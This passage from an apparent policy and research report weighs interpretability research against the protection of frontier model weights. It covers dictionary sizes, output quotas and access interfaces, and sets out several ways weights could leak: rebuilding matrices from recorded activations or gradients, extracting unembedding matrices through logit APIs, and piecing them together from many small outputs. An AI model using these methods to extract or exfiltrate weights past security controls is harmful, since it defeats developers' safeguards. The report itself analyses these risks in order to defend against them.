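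The examples that activate a feature most strongly can also be misleading. Anthropic's best-known feature responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, objects that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Anthropic had found that weaker activations included other landmarks and similar bridges, but argued that the strongest activations matter most to the model's behaviour. That may justify the feature's name when researchers amplify it, but using it to detect mentions of the bridge would still require a high activation threshold.

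One test of a sparse dictionary replaces the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Lieberum and colleagues found that predictions worsened more when they replaced the residual stream than when they replaced the output of a single layer. The residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, so errors there affect much more information.

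Another test sets one feature's strength by hand while the model runs. Anthropic tested a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to addition in code, even when a function adds by calling another function. The researchers gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and raised the feature to five times its normal maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. When the researchers raised a feature for coding errors, the model invented an error message for correct code.

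These tests give much better evidence than labels do that a feature affects behaviour. They also require running the model's remaining layers after the change, so a researcher with only a file of activations could fit and label the dictionary but couldn't run the tests.

### Saving activations or producing them as needed

One billion tokens at one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model produce 10⁹ × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 16 TB of activations. A dictionary with 1,048,576 features stores a read direction and a write direction for each feature, so it takes up 2 × 1,048,576 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 34 GB. The activations are nearly 500 times as large as the dictionary.

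The alternative is to produce activations during training and discard them after use. This needs only a small buffer, but the model has to run whenever a dictionary trains. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as producing them again. Saving them also let the researchers try different sparsity settings and retrain dictionaries whenever they wanted.

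A rough estimate for the Llama model supports the same conclusion. Running its first 40 layers on a billion tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, while training a dictionary of 131,072 features on the resulting activations takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹. Someone who trained five such dictionaries in turn and recomputed the activations each time would spend most of the computation running the model. Training a dictionary with a million features takes about 10²⁰ operations, so saving the activations avoids a smaller share of the total computation.

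Using stored activations also requires fast disks. Training one dictionary on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model meant reading more than 1 GiB per second. Lieberum and colleagues used shared servers that read each block of data once and passed it to several training jobs. They would favour generating activations during training, rather than storing them, if disk space were limited, the disks were slow, or the settings were known in advance.

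Saving activations lets the weights stay on one protected machine while dictionaries train on another. The second machine would need protection too, since activations can reveal information about the weights. The sizes below are for the Llama model at 16 bits per number, with 50 bytes per label and 6 bytes per graph connection.

| Product | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations, one billion tokens, one layer | 16 TB |
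| Activations, one billion tokens, all 80 layers | 1.3 PB |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 16,384 features per layer | 891 GB |
| Dictionary of 1,048,576 features, one layer | 34 GB |
| Labels for those features | 52 MB |
| One feature, both directions | 33 kB |
| Attribution graph with 2,000 connections | 12 kB |

At RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour, sending the activations for one layer would take about 4,700 years, and sending the dictionary would take almost ten years. The labels would take five and a half days, and a single feature would take about five minutes.

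### How large the real projects have been

The largest dictionaries that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2024 each covered one layer of a commercial model. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Anthropic's largest had 34 million features, of which about 12 million worked. The other 65 percent or so were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

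Only 7 percent of the features in OpenAI's dictionary were dead, so it had more working features than Anthropic's despite being half the size. Gao and colleagues kept dead features rare partly by starting each feature's read direction equal to its write direction. They also added a loss that trained dead features to predict whatever the rest of the dictionary failed to rebuild.

Larger dictionaries need more text and more computation per token. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the number of features to the power of 0.65, so a dictionary with ten times as many features needed about 4.5 times as much text. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

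Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covers whole models with more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Together they contain more than 30 million features. Each dictionary was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project saved about 20 PiB of activations and, according to Google DeepMind (2024), used about 15 percent as much computing power as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

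Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters to build it. The five models have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the dictionaries have more than 20 times as many parameters as the models. For the basic autoencoders alone, McDougall and colleagues list three locations, two widths and two sparsity levels for every layer. That makes 2,256 dictionaries across the models' 188 layers, and each also has a version for the chat-trained model.

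The dictionaries for the chat models took less compute to train because McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the base models' dictionaries on conversations. In the earlier project, dictionaries trained on a base model worked almost as well on its chat version, judged by their effect on the model's predictions. A developer may therefore not need to train new dictionaries from scratch after each round of fine-tuning.

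Most users need only a small part of such a collection. The release post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommends that most people looking for features related to a behaviour use dictionaries with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active per token. Research on training methods can also be done on a much smaller scale. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained some of its dictionaries on activations from one layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, collected over 50 million tokens. At 16 bits per number, those activations would take up 230 GB.

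### Do dictionaries repay the cost?

Researchers still have no agreed way to measure a dictionary's quality, as Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 and McDougall and colleagues repeated in 2025. Different measures can make the same dictionary look excellent or poor. A common one compares the damage from using the dictionary's reconstructions with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. Replacing the residual stream with zeros does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent on this measure, but only 10 percent on the share-of-training measure that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their subcomponents.

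A more practical test compares a dictionary with a simpler method on a useful task. For detecting a known concept, the obvious alternative is a linear probe, a single direction trained on labelled examples to separate two kinds of text. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from sparse autoencoders, and gave basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority. A probe for one layer of the Llama model takes up 16 kB and needs no dictionary.

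The team still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. McDougall and colleagues explain that over the previous year they had become less excited about inventing new kinds of autoencoder and more interested in using existing ones to debug strange behaviour and trace circuits. Their open questions include how dictionaries compare with simple baselines on real tasks.

Supporters of sparse dictionaries can reply that a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar argument for using crosscoders to compare models, since ordinary behavioural tests also depend on knowing what to test. Finding their copyright-refusal feature with a linear probe would have required labelled examples of the behaviour.

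They also used contrasting examples of behaviour to find directions for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" in a Llama model, then looked for similar directions among the crosscoder's 131,072 features. The best cosine similarities were 0.35, 0.26 and 0.38, well above the roughly 0.07 expected from random directions. But no single feature matches any of the three traits, so someone searching the dictionary for a sycophancy feature could easily miss the direction that controls sycophancy.

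Although no single feature represented sycophancy, the dictionary's features together captured much of the relevant information. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated the sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen by averaging the most similar shared features, and the translated direction made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

Simple methods can also compete with sparse dictionaries at discovery. For narrowly fine-tuned models, averaging the difference in activations between the base and fine-tuned models did about as well as the Delta-Crosscoder. But this result is little evidence about finding unknown features in a single model, where there is no second set of activations to subtract.

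The case for training a dictionary is weak when researchers already have labelled examples of what they want to detect, and stronger when they want a list of candidates to investigate. The cost is also easier to justify for open models. Google paid once for Gemma Scope, and anyone can download the dictionaries and test them on the public weights. A developer that keeps its weights secret would have to pay for its own dictionaries, and outside researchers could test the features only by running experiments on the protected system.

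## How much of the weights can an analysis give away in its results?

Outside researchers who test features on a protected system need some results back, so somebody has to decide which results may leave. The output limits described earlier put a strict upper limit on what those results can reveal, since a 16 kB file can't carry more than 16 kB of information about the weights. Some ordinary results come much closer to that limit than others. A sparse autoencoder for one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model can take up 34 GB without reproducing any of the model's matrices, while 268 MB of recorded activations can be enough to reconstruct one. If a thief already has most of the model, a small file may also be enough to supply the rest.

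### Results that are the weights in another form

A full SVD and a faithful parameter decomposition are both bulky copies of the original matrix, so the rules should treat them as weights.

A few pieces of an SVD give away much less. The Llama query matrix has 8,192 pieces, each consisting of one singular value and its two directions and taking up 33 kB. But 820 jobs that each returned a different ten pieces would together return the whole matrix. A limit on each job can't prevent this, so the system has to keep a running total of what it has returned from each matrix, across all jobs and users.

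A difference between two checkpoints gives the new model to anyone who holds the old one. The rank-16 updates for all the Llama matrices take up 414 MB, or 0.3 percent of the size of the model, which is within RAND's example limit of 1 percent a year. That limit makes sense against a thief who starts with none of the weights, but it offers little protection if the base model is public or an earlier version has leaked. In either case, a developer should protect the difference as it would the new model's weights, whatever its size.

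Some results are harmful even though they contain almost none of the weights. A direction that helps to undo unlearning, like those Zhong and Raghunathan found, would take only 16 kB in the Llama model, so no practical limit on output size would block it.

### Recorded inputs and outputs

A matrix can also leave the system as a recording of what it does. Suppose someone doesn't know the introduction's four-weight matrix, but has recorded that it turns (3, 1) into (5, 7) and (1, 3) into (7, 5). If the first row is (a, b), the first number in each output gives an equation:

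3a + b = 5 and a + 3b = 7

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 2. The second numbers give 3c + d = 7 and c + 3d = 5, so the second row is (2, 1). The recording is therefore enough to work out the whole matrix.

The two inputs have to be independent. If the second had been (6, 2), the output would have been (10, 14), double the first output. The new equation, 6a + 2b = 10, would have added no information, and the first row could still have been (1, 2), (0, 5) or infinitely many others.

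In general, reconstructing a matrix from its recorded inputs and outputs requires as many independent inputs as the matrix has input dimensions. For the Llama query matrix, that is 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 words of text. The inputs and outputs together take up 268 MB at 16 bits per number. Rounding errors, and directions that ordinary text seldom uses, would make the reconstruction less accurate, though recording more tokens would improve it.

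The recording is twice the size of the matrix, so a limit on total output that prevents copying the matrix directly also prevents exporting the recording. The danger comes from rules that set a higher limit for activations because they are considered less sensitive than weights. A researcher exporting activations to train a dictionary may want them for a billion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as are needed to recover the query matrix.

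A system could release only the input activations or only the output activations of each matrix, but this protects the weights only if nobody else has the other set. If one researcher has the inputs and another has the outputs for the same text, together they can determine the matrix just as well as someone with a single file containing both.

A whole feed-forward layer is harder to reconstruct because the simple equations no longer hold once its nonlinear function is included. But a transcoder trained on the same kind of recording works as an approximate substitute. For the Llama model, 80 transcoders with 16,384 features each would take up 43 GB and stand in for 113 GB of feed-forward matrices.

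In Bushnaq and colleagues' tests, transcoders trained to work together replaced the model's feed-forward layers much better than those trained separately, so a set trained together deserves stricter rules than a single transcoder. A sparse autoencoder only rebuilds its own input, so it can't replace a layer.

### What commercial interfaces revealed

A model's outputs alone are sometimes enough to reveal one of its matrices. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the unembedding matrices of two OpenAI models with only a customer's access. The unembedding matrix is the last in the model and produces the score for each token.

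The scores expose the matrix because the vocabulary is much larger than the model's width. Suppose a toy model has a final vector of one number and a vocabulary of three words, with weights 1, 2 and −1. If the number is 3, the scores are (3, 6, −3), and if it is −2, they are (−2, −4, 2). Every list of scores is a multiple of (1, 2, −1), which reveals that the width is 1 and the weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : −1. The scale of the weights stays unknown, because doubling them and halving the number gives the same scores.

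In a real model, the lists of scores combine thousands of such patterns, and the number of patterns is the model's width. The unknown scale becomes an unknown square matrix as wide as the model. Apart from that ambiguity, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last weight matrix of OpenAI's ada and babbage models almost exactly, for less than $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last matrix would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed the results, and the team deleted the data afterwards.

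The last matrix holds a small share of a large model's weights. In a 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-4's, it would have 819 million weights, or 1.2 percent of the total.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack had relied on two features that looked harmless, which let customers see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues suggested prohibiting the use of both features in one request, but calculated that this would make the attack only ten times more expensive. A $20 attack would then cost $200, which would not deter a serious attacker. They found it more effective to stop customers from changing scores at all, though this also prevents some legitimate uses.

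Most models normalise the final vector to a fixed length, which constrains the scores further and can resolve much of the ambiguity the attack leaves. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, later used this constraint to extend the attack, estimating the last layer's parameters more fully in a model with a width of 64. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so a model 8,192 wide would take about four trillion times as long. They consider the method infeasible for production models.

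Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) report in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that a ranking of the whole vocabulary is enough to approximate the last matrix, even without the probabilities. Returning only a short list of the top tokens prevents this.

The 2026 study of rankings says that access to token probabilities is increasingly rare, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that many frontier interfaces, including Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models, return scores for the top 20 tokens. Even lists that short can leak information about the activations. In the same paper, simple classifiers trained on these lists recovered information that a user might expect to stay hidden, performing better than chance with as few as 100 examples.

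Outside evaluators may receive more detailed scores than customers do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators could use token probabilities to work out a model's width. They think companies can probably manage this risk with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and records of who did what. They also think the benefits of deeper access might outweigh its drawbacks.

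### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer, because of the model's nonlinear functions. In a 2026 preprint on toy models, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar offers another reason: many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. In one example, the inputs to a layer varied in only 8 of 64 directions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix could change freely without affecting any output.

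This shows that outputs can't determine the exact weights. But a thief doesn't need weights that have no effect on real inputs, and could use any set that produces the same outputs. In practice, the deeper layers are protected because nobody has found an efficient way to compute such a set for a large model from its final scores.

Interpretability jobs can weaken that protection by returning results from inside the model. If a job records the input and output of a matrix at layer 40, a researcher can try to recover that matrix without working through the other 79 layers. Evidence that production models are hard for customers to steal is therefore of little use in judging what a researcher with access to activations could learn.

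Choosing the inputs also makes weights easier to recover. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head that accepts any vectors and returns one number. It proves that about d² queries are enough to recover the parameters of a model of width d, because the right inputs turn each answer into a linear equation. At a width of 8,192, that is 67 million queries. If the head works with only 128 dimensions, the number needed is proportional to 128 × 8,192, or about a million. With several heads, queries can no longer recover the exact parameters, because different weights can again give identical outputs.

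Gradients can reveal more per query than outputs. If a model computes 3x + 2y, one output gives a single equation for the two weights, while the gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, 2), the weights themselves. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that a two-layer ReLU network can be reconstructed from gradients in a number of queries that doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has. In their experiments, reconstruction took orders of magnitude fewer queries with gradients than with predictions.

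The 2018 result matters for RAND's suggested fine-tuning interface, which returns gradients for the inputs. It suggests counting returned gradients as activations, even when a researcher describes them as explanations. The result is for a two-layer network, which is far simpler than a language model, so it doesn't show that the interface is unsafe.

### Small answers, repeated many times

RAND warns about a function that returns a single weight, because repeated calls could copy the whole model. Each call returns only two bytes, but 70 billion calls would return every weight in the Llama model. At a thousand calls a second, that would take a little over two years.

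The warning also applies to functions that return a loss, if the researcher can supply the formula. A standard loss measures how well the model predicts text and reveals little about any one weight, but a researcher who writes the formula also decides what information the result contains. A reviewer who checks only that the output is a single score would miss this difference.

A score stored as a 32-bit number can carry up to four bytes. If each score requires one second of computation, a caller would need 277 years to receive as much data as a 35 GB, 4-bit copy of the Llama model contains. The 414 MB of rank-16 updates would take just over three years. Rounding each score to a whole percentage leaves 101 possible values, or less than seven bits, so both transfers would take nearly five times as long. This rounding wouldn't affect most research, though some experiments depend on very small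 changes in loss.

Results from a fixed, reviewed program can reveal much less about the weights than their size suggests. For example, a matrix's singular values, without its singular vectors, leave nearly all of the matrix undetermined. Feature labels describe what a model represents without including the numbers it uses to represent it, though they may still contain other secrets, such as a private name from the training data.

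The table shows what someone could rebuild from honest results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, at 16 bits per number unless stated otherwise.

| Result | What it is enough to rebuild | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full SVD of one query matrix | The matrix | 268 MB |
| Inputs and outputs of that matrix, 8,192 independent tokens | The matrix, apart from rounding errors | 268 MB |
| Rank-16 updates for all 560 matrices | The tuned model, for someone with the base model | 414 MB |
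| 80 transcoders, 16,384 features each | An approximation of the feed-forward layers | 43 GB |
| Sparse autoencoder, 1,048,576 features, one layer | No layer or matrix | 34 GB |
| Labels for those features | No layer or matrix | 52 MB |
| Singular values of all 560 matrices, 32 bits each | No layer or matrix | 14 MB |
| One accuracy score, to the nearest percent | No layer or matrix | Less than 1 byte |

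The word "honest" matters because a malicious researcher could write a program that outputs 52 MB of anything in place of 52 MB of labels. For unreviewed code, the safe assumption is that every byte of output is a byte of weights, so only the size column is relevant. The middle column becomes useful once someone has checked the program and confirmed that the system runs that version.

### The value of a noisy or partial copy

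Some of these leaks would give a thief only an approximation or a small part of the weights. Noise offers little protection. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that small open models remained useful after heavy compression if they were then retrained a little.

In the 2026 study of token rankings, a single training step changed no weight of a small model by more than about 0.0001. The model could then no longer produce any of 100 full rankings taken from the original, even though such a small change would hardly affect its usefulness. Because rankings are this sensitive to the weights, a developer or an investigator could use them to check whether supposedly leaked weights are genuine.

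Adding noise to results is also an unreliable way to hide a model's design. When Khilar added random noise as large as the scores, the estimate of the last matrix became less accurate, but the estimate of the width was still exactly right. More structured changes may work better. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768 by adding nearly inactive dimensions, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores with methods inspired by watermarking.

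There is less evidence about partial copies. A few matrices from a dense model would probably be of little use, since every token passes through all the layers and a thief would have to train replacements for the missing ones. But the compression study assumes without testing that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, and RAND's doubt that 1 percent of the weights would be useful is also a judgement.

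The exposed last layers are the closest thing to a real case of results giving away weights. Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, though they thought it might help with other attacks or reveal details of a company's fine-tuning service. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which independently reported the same weakness, argues that providers need not change their practices, and that customers can use the exposed information to audit a model and detect when a provider has changed it. Both papers give reason not to worry much about exposing a single last layer, but a fragment from the middle of a model, or a collection of fragments, might be more useful to an attacker.

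A fragment that nobody could run can also reveal details of the model's architecture. The dimensions of one query matrix reveal the model's width, and a list of singular values for every matrix also reveals the number of layers. RAND notes that a model's architecture is so much smaller than its weights that an engineer could memorize it and leave with it. A developer that wants to keep its architecture secret will have to restrict who sees the results, because an output limit loose enough to permit any research would also let those few numbers through.

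## Which analyses can run as submitted jobs, and which need interactive exploration?

An output limit restricts how many bytes a job can return, but for some kinds of research the number of rounds matters more. A round ends when someone looks at a result and decides what to run next. Computing the singular values of every matrix takes one round, though the output runs to megabytes. A search for the attention heads behind one behaviour may return only a few kilobytes at a time but take ten rounds.

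The table sorts the main methods by both measures, using sizes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month per researcher. Interface A offers reviewed functions, B runs any code but limits the output, and C is an isolated room. The rounds and interfaces are inferences from how researchers did the published work, mostly on open models, and nobody has confirmed them on a protected model. Question marks show the least certain entries.

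| Analysis | What it reads | What has to leave | Share of quota | Rounds | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values of every matrix | Weights | 14 MB of values | 1.4% | 1 | A |
| Composition scores for all pairs of heads | Weights | 78 MB of scores | 7.8% | 1 | A |
| Words closest to each head's singular directions | Weights | 26 MB of word lists | 2.6% | 1 | A |
| Average activation difference between checkpoints | Both models' activations | 82 kB of vectors | 0.01% | 1, then several to interpret it (?) | A |
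| Crosscoder, 131,072 features | Both models' activations | 6.6 MB of labels | 0.7% | 2 to 5 (?) | B |
| Sparse dictionary, 1,048,576 features | Activations | 52 MB of labels | 5.2% | 2 to 5 (?) | B |
| Parameter decomposition of one query matrix | Weights, activations and gradients | 0.8 MB of labels (?) | 0.1% (?) | 5 or more (?) | B |
| Attribution graph for one prompt, transcoders already trained | Activations | 12 kB | 0.001% | 1 | A |
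| Circuit behind a behaviour nobody has studied | Activations, sometimes weights | About 2 MB (?) | 0.2% (?) | About 10 (?) | B, or A with a general ablation tool |
| Development of a new method | Anything | Unknown | Unknown | Dozens or more (?) | Open models first, then B or C (?) |

An "A" means a security team could plausibly review the program once and then let people run it often. RAND's examples of reviewed functions include none of these programs.

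The first three rows total 118 MB, so a researcher could collect all of them in a month using about an eighth of the quota. Under the stricter allowance of 17 MB a month per researcher, the dictionary's labels would take three months to send, while the results for a new circuit would use about four days' allowance. Strict output limits therefore harm surveys of a whole model most, while slow reviews harm circuit work most.

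### Do the one-round jobs really take one round?

A simple rule for dividing the analyses is more accurate about how each kind of work starts than about how it ends. Under this rule, spectral summaries and checkpoint comparisons use reviewed functions, dictionary training runs as one long job, and only circuit work and new methods need interactive exploration.

A spectral summary takes one round if the researcher only wants the summary. A developer could run the same function on every checkpoint and look for sudden changes. At 14 MB per summary, a month's quota would cover 71 checkpoints. But to find out whether an unusual singular value at layer 40 matters, a researcher has to run the model, as Staats and colleagues did when they compared outlier directions with real activations.

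Averaging the difference in activations between two checkpoints takes one job, but the agent that identified the purpose of the fine-tuning also questioned both models. The first job could do some of this in advance. If it steered the model with each of the five average vectors on 20 standard prompts and returned 200 tokens per reply, the replies would total 80 kB. The researcher would need another round only if the standard prompts didn't bring out the trait.

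Dictionary training takes several rounds because training runs can go wrong. Anthropic's largest dictionary, for example, had dead features. Parameter decomposition also needs tuning for each new model. A researcher can submit five sparsity settings at once and request a log of 10,000 loss values from each, or 200 kB in total. The data and the dictionaries can stay inside throughout. Some failed runs will still need another attempt, but waiting a day for review matters less when each run takes a day or more.

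### Three kinds of interactive work

Interactive work can mean browsing a finished product, running new interventions on a model, or reading its raw weights. These activities need very different access.

Browsing finished results doesn't require the model. The online paper by Bushnaq and colleagues has interactive figures that let readers explore a completed decomposition. A protected system could offer something similar and send out only the pages that people open. A page with a feature's label, 30 excerpts of 41 tokens and an activation value for each token would take up about 7.4 kB. Someone who opened 500 such pages every working day would use 81 MB a month, or 8 percent of the quota. Downloading the pages for all million features would take almost eight months, even using the full quota.

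New interventions require a running model. The researcher removes an attention head or strengthens a feature, and the system returns the changed answer or a score. This can feel like exploration even when every request is a submitted job. *NDIF*, a poster abstract, describes the NDIF team's Workbench as a tool for rapid exploration of model behaviour.

Reading raw weights means a person looks at individual numbers in a matrix. Running a program that reads the whole matrix and returns a list of words doesn't count, because the person sees only the list.

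The next table classifies six published case studies in this way.

| Case study | Browsed a product | Ran new interventions | Read raw weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tarian" attends to "Liber" in GPT-2 (Kamoda and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Singular directions for jobs and industries (Molina) | Yes | No | No |
| Quotation-mark circuit (Gao and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, 9 edges |
| Surprised emoticons (Bushnaq and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
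| Copyright refusals (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | No |

Four of the six analyses needed new interventions, but only one needed a person to look at individual weights, and only for nine connections. Even the emoticon edit, which rewrote part of a matrix, could have run without anyone seeing the weights. The researchers had to choose the right subcomponent and the token "o", but a program could have copied the new direction into place.

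These six studies suggest that researchers need to read raw weights much less often than they need to run programs on them. But six is a small sample, and papers usually describe the approach that worked. A researcher with the weights on their own machine might print part of a matrix to find a bug and never mention it.

### An investigation in eight rounds

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a protected model completes the sentence about Mary and John. The model is the size of the Llama model and has 5,120 attention heads. The researcher writes 100 prompts of 20 tokens, each with two names, and measures the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. The findings below are invented, but the sizes follow from the dimensions.

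| Round | Job | Finding that decides the next job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove each head in turn and return the average change in the gap | 30 heads matter | 20 kB |
| 2 | Return those heads' attention on every prompt | The heads seem to have three roles | 1.26 MB |
| 3 | Block the effect of each of the 30 heads on each later one | A possible circuit | 1.7 kB |
| 4 | Remove all 30 heads together | The model still gets 60 prompts right | 0.4 kB |
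| 5 | Repeat round 1 with the 30 heads removed | Ten other heads take over | 20 kB |
| 6 | Return the attention of those ten | They copy names too | 420 kB |
| 7 | Freeze all other heads at their average and try 1,000 new prompts | The 40 heads are usually enough | 4 kB |
| 8 | Let an optimiser partly restore the other heads | The circuit passes or fails | 4 kB |

The total is 1.73 MB, or 0.17 percent of the monthly quota. At RAND's slower example rate of 400 KB an hour, it would take a little over four hours to send. Nearly all of it is attention patterns, which the researcher could reduce further by requesting only those for the last token. Tripling the number of rounds to allow for dead ends would bring the total to only about 5 MB.

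Reviews could take much longer than the transfers. The eight rounds use five programs, because rounds 1 and 5 share one, as do rounds 2 and 6, and rounds 4 and 7. If each program took a day to review and the researcher wrote each one only when it was needed, the reviews would take five days. A researcher who knew in advance which programs were needed could submit all five on the first day.

A program can also merge some rounds by picking the 30 most important heads itself and going straight on to rounds 2 and 3. If the model still succeeds without those heads, the program can repeat the scan automatically. Together, these steps reduce eight rounds to three or four. But only someone who has seen other heads take over in another model is likely to include the instruction to repeat the scan in advance. If the circuit fails in round 8, as the six-subcomponent circuit for "her" did, the researcher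 has to rethink it.

None of the jobs returns any weights. The investigation requires repeatedly observing the model's behaviour under ablation, so a general tool that a security team has reviewed once suits it well.

### What researchers have asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed AI researchers and analyzed published safety papers to find out what access different kinds of research need. They sorted access into five categories: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting related material such as training data and earlier checkpoints. Many evaluations needed only sampling, preferably after fine-tuning. Interpretability research was among the most demanding and often required both inspecting and modifying internals.

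Researchers dropped some projects on behaviours that appear only in the most capable models, because they couldn't get suitable access to any of those models.

This is good evidence that interpretability researchers need access to internals, but weaker evidence that they need a live session, because Bucknall and Trager classify access by what a researcher can see or change, and a submitted job allows both. Their categories for inspecting and modifying include inserting custom functions, which lets researchers run their own computations on the model's internal values. NNsight's getters and setters allow roughly the same thing.

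Bucknall and Trager's recommendations are more cautious than their findings. They propose that developers offer trusted researchers a special interface with output scores, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about each model. The core list doesn't include inspecting or modifying internals, so it would support hardly any of the analyses in the first table. They expected access to internals to become more important if interpretability produced reliable, standard tests, and the researchers they interviewed disagreed about how attainable that was. Waiting for such tests is a problem because nobody can show that a method is reliable on frontier models without trying it on them.

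Stable versions belong on the list. If the developer replaced the model after round four of an eight-round investigation, the earlier results might no longer apply.

Researchers have since given more attention to time. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. The middle level gives limited access to internals, such as some activations, and the highest gives full access, including gradients and fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues treat the length of an evaluation separately, and note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each new program takes a day to review, an evaluator can run five in sequence in a working week, which is just enough for the name investigation if nothing goes wrong. With twenty working days, the evaluator could recover from several failures.

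Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators can use tools on a model's internals through an API, without direct access to its parameters. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, asked for more access than this. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wanted evaluators of unreleased models ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The comparison with an employee is useful for interpretability, but it doesn't guarantee that evaluators could read the weights directly, since employees can't do so under RAND's Level 3.

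### Can researchers rehearse on open models?

The case for relying on submitted jobs is strongest if researchers can explore elsewhere. They would develop a method on an open-weight model, which they can inspect freely, and then submit a finished program to the protected system. Parameter decomposition, the projection kernel and most methods for comparing checkpoints came from work on small or open models. Testing the program on an open model first removes ordinary bugs and shows researchers which surprises to plan for.

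Some developers publish much more than weights. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire, the interpretability company where Bushnaq works, had used Ai2's fully open post-training materials to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes. A researcher could develop that kind of analysis on open materials like these before asking a company to run it on private training data.

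The plan depends on the open model being similar enough to the protected one. The NDIF team report in their poster abstract that a survey of 184 interpretability studies found a 40 percent performance gap on the MMLU test between the models people usually study and frontier systems. They don't say whether this means 40 percentage points or a relative difference. The figure is also probably older than it looks, because the studies appear to be the same 184 that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took from a survey published in 2024.

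Much of that gap came from researchers choosing weak models when stronger open ones were available, so it counts less against open models as substitutes than its size suggests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that laboratories with high-end processors could study models of up to 70 billion parameters, but a model with 530 billion needs about 1 TB of processor memory, spread over several machines, just to run. Shared services can remove that obstacle without anyone releasing a frontier model's weights.

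*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trailed the most advanced closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That estimate is too old to describe the present gap. Even models with similar test scores may work differently inside.

Methods can fail when researchers move them to another model. In Cao and colleagues' tests of interpretability, VPD's subcomponents scored well above chance on GPT-2 small but barely above chance on two larger models. A team that had perfected VPD on a GPT-2-sized model and then run it on a protected model as a single submitted job could easily have received thousands of meaningless labels, and would have needed more rounds to find out why.

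If a behaviour appears only in the protected model, researchers can test their tools on an open model but can't use it to predict what they will find. Fixed jobs are probably enough to measure something that researchers already understand, such as whether a known feature has grown stronger since the last checkpoint. To explain something new, they need to be able to run further analyses based on earlier results. A few dozen calls to a good ablation tool would often be enough for this, and researchers would seldom need a copy of the weights.

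### Letting an AI agent do the exploring

An AI agent inside the protected system could carry out most of the rounds itself. It might run a hundred experiments, choosing each one based on the last, and send out only a report, which would be about 30 kB if it were 5,000 words long.

An agent based on GPT-5 identified what narrowly fine-tuned models had learned. This result is encouraging, but the task was easier than most because each model had one strong, peculiar trait.

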